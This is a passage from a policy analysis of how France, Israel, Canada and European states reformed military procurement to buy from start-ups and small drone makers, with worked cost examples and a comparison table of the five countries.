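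The two figures may not count the same companies, which could explain part of such a large rise in two years. The 2024 figure includes start-ups, but it is unclear whether the earlier one does. That alone shouldn't make a large difference, since most start-ups are small businesses already. It would matter more if only one of the figures included mid-sized firms, which in France can have several thousand employees. The published percentages don't rule this out.

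Small firms' share can also rise without their winning any more money. In a hypothetical case, they receive €3 billion in both years, but total spending in the sample falls from €21.4 billion to €12 billion because the ministry places no large order for ships or aircraft. Their share then rises from 14 to 25 percent. Ruling out this explanation would require the amounts in euros, counted by the same method in both years, and a separate figure for drones.

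If the increase is real, it would be good evidence that a country can widen access without creating more buying offices, because the DGA kept its central role throughout.

### Israel's wartime orders

Between October 2023 and September 2024, Israel's defence ministry placed orders worth $189 million with 86 start-ups and small companies, about five times as much as in the previous year. As in France, a central body supports such firms. The ministry's research directorate, the DDR&D, helps them with paperwork, contract terms, field tests and money for prototypes.

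The ministry has presented the increase as a result of its policy, but the war in Gaza began in the first week of the period. A war gives soldiers urgent needs, loosens the budget and makes officials more willing to accept an unfinished product. Without a similar country at peace to compare Israel with, the effect of the policy can't be separated from that of the war. The figures also end in September 2024, so they can't show whether firms kept their orders when the pressure eased.

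Orders averaged about $2.2 million per firm, enough to fund the illustrative start-up, which spends $1.5 million a month, for about six weeks. A few companies may have received much more. The total also doesn't distinguish prototypes from production, and investors would value one large repeat order more than a fivefold rise in purchases of test equipment. Still, 86 suppliers in a year is a lot for a small country, and an Israeli start-up can show foreign customers that a fighting army has bought its product.

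### Canada's list of suppliers

Canada separated approving suppliers from deciding what to buy. Its defence department and its Defence Investment Agency launched the Defence Drone Initiative on 23 July 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Canada's Drone Marketplace Placed Its First Orders* (2026), companies applied by 14 August to join a list, and officials judged them pass or fail on broad ability. More than 500 applied and 397 qualified. New firms can apply every three months until July 2027, and then every six months until 2031.

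When the forces need something, they hold a short competition among companies on the list. This should help small firms, because they prove their eligibility once instead of with every bid. The saving is smaller in practice, because firms must still meet technical and security requirements in each competition. Volatus Aerospace, a drone maker on the list, says about 62 percent of the qualified companies have 25 employees or fewer.

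Officials awarded the first contracts, worth up to C$50 million in total, to six companies on 10 September, seven weeks after the launch. Volatus and another drone maker, Draganfly, have said that their orders start with 100 drones and can grow to 5,000. Volatus called this arrangement an "off-ramp" for suppliers that prove unable to make large numbers.

Only a small part of Draganfly's contract, which is worth up to C$25 million, is a firm order. If the maximum covers 5,000 drones at one price, each costs C$5,000 and the first 100, the firm order, bring in C$500,000, or 2 percent of the total. Draganfly had revenue of C$2.05 million in its latest quarter, so the firm order equals about three weeks' sales. The option to buy the rest limits the government's risk well, but it doesn't help a company finance a factory until officials exercise it.

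The two firms that have disclosed their terms also aren't typical venture-backed start-ups, because both are listed on a stock exchange and had other customers. Draganfly already supplied the US military (Gupta, 2026, *Saskatoon company that supplies US military joins Canada's new drone program*). Both firms can wait for the larger order more easily than a young company with one product.

Canada has continued to place orders. In November an Ottawa company, Robotics Centre, won a C$4.5 million contract to supply the army with uncrewed aircraft and ground stations (Fleming, *Ottawa defence company lands $4.5M drone contract*, 2026). On 4 December the Defence Investment Agency gave Dominion Dynamics C$17 million to develop an underwater drone that looks for mines, with a working prototype due by October 2027 (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa chooses Canadian firm for $17M contract to develop marine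 drone*, 2026). This is an ordinary prototype contract, so Dominion could face the valley of death, the gap between prototype and production, in a year's time.

In September, Eliot Pence, the founder of Dominion, was among the Ottawa founders who thought the reforms were paying off (Sali, 2026, *Ottawa firms see signs that defence procurement reforms are paying off*). Founders who hope to win contracts have reason to praise the government, and those who have lost out have reason to complain. But Canadian firms got their first marketplace orders within seven weeks of the launch, which anyone can check.

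Canada's budget sets aside C$2.3 billion for the initiative over five years, so manufacturing may be a more immediate obstacle than money. Volatus says Canada has almost no mature drone technology in large-scale production, and its first drones may rely on foreign kits. It estimates that building 10,000 small drones a month would take 40,000 electric motors and about two million rare-earth magnets, and Canada has no domestic supply of either. The first real test of the initiative's design will come when a company has delivered 100 good drones and officials must decide whether to order the other 4,900.

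### Many small buyers in Europe

Each of these governments is trying to help domestic firms. Germany's three attack-drone suppliers are all German, and Canada's first marketplace orders were open only to Canadian firms. This gives a new company a protected first customer but closes neighbouring markets to it. A start-up in a small European country may find that its own army wants only 100 drones, while the larger armies next door prefer local suppliers.

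The cost of testing makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that qualifying a drone with an army costs €1.5 million, and that the firm earns €12,000 on each drone it sells for €60,000. It needs an order of at least 125 drones to recover the cost. If ten armies each wanted 100 drones and bought separately, no firm would bid. If they bought together, the firm would earn €12 million on 1,000 drones, or €10.5 million after paying for one qualification.

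If ten armies accepted each other's test results, they would produce the same €10.5 million, and each could still choose its own drone and sign its own contract. Joint buying is also riskier for firms than mutual recognition, because a firm that loses a joint competition loses ten customers at once. Shared tests and standards could therefore help a young company more than a shared buying office would.

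SAFE, the EU's main new instrument, offers governments up to €150 billion in loans for defence. Participation is voluntary and each government decides how to spend its share, according to *Scaling Innovation*, a policy brief by Rácz and Ogryzko (2026) for the German Council on Foreign Relations. They expect many governments to put their own industries first, which they warn could result in fragmented national projects. Their main concern is Ukraine's access to the money. Fifteen countries had included joint projects with Ukraine in their plans by February 2026, but the European Commission has little power to require more.

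SAFE therefore adds money without adding a central buyer. An EU purchasing office would probably add a layer of administration, at least at first, because national governments would still write requirements and approve the funds. A German share above €25 million would presumably still need the budget committee's approval. Carril's case for a single European market is strongest for tanks and aircraft, where long production runs save the most and designs change slowly.

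Past joint projects suggest that governments find it easier to buy an existing weapon together than to develop a new one. Norway paid more than half of the cost of Germany's two new Patriot units, and the BAAINBw ordered them less than three weeks after parliament approved the order. France and Germany have spent years planning a common tank, which requires them to agree on a design. In October France's chief of defence staff said that Germany had decided to leave the project, though Pistorius denies that it has ended. Joint purchases of attack drones that have already passed their tests therefore look more promising than a joint European drone programme.

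Rácz and Ogryzko recommend that EU states study Ukraine's mixture of central and unit-level buying. An EU-wide version could be a catalogue of approved drones from which any army, or even any brigade, could order. Some Ukrainian makers would have to redesign their drones to get on the list. Ukrainian specialists attach explosives to many attack drones by hand, and dozens of these specialists are seriously injured each month, which European armies would not accept.

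### Five cases side by side

| Country | Who controls the contract | Evidence of orders to newer or smaller firms | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | BAAINBw, with parliament's approval above €25 million | €536 million approved for Helsing and Stark | Whether series orders follow qualification |
| Britain | Teams within the defence ministry | 13 contracts worth at most £52 million | Who will receive the £5 billion for drones |
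| France | DGA | Share of spending up from 14 to 25 percent | Whether both years count the same firms |
| Israel | Defence ministry | $189 million for 86 firms in a year | Whether the orders continued |
| Canada | Defence department and Defence Investment Agency | Six first awards worth up to C$50 million | Whether officials order more than the first 100 drones |

Germany has approved by far the most money for individual start-ups, but the recipients, Helsing and Stark, were already among Europe's best-funded. The €536 million it approved is also only about 0.4 percent of Germany's reported defence spending for 2026. Canada moved fastest, but its firm orders were the smallest. Britain reorganised its offices before it had settled its budget, and its awards to new firms have stayed small. This pattern is consistent with available money mattering more than the structure of the buying office,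 but the five countries differ in too many other ways to establish that.

Central bodies kept the contracts in all five reforms, so none of them tested decentralised buying. The reforms can show that a central buyer can order from new firms, but not whether those firms would have received more orders, or received them sooner, if brigades or separate services had been able to buy for themselves. The reforms also came while defence budgets were rising quickly or a war was under way, so some of the orders would probably have been placed without them.

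Case reports are biased too. Ministries announce first orders but rarely lapsed options, and companies publicise contract ceilings. Most firms that applied and failed are missing from these reports. Canada's list had more than 100 unsuccessful applicants in its first round, and nobody has reported what became of them.

Germany's €25 million rule allows a better test. Contracts worth €20 million and €30 million should be fairly similar, but only the larger one needs parliament's approval. If the approval itself is an obstacle, contracts just above the threshold should take noticeably longer to get from the end of trials to signature, and officials should write an unusually large number of contracts just below it. The BAAINBw has the dates and values needed to check. Canada's officials could make a similar comparison by tracking companies that narrowly won or narrowly lost a first order of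 100 drones.
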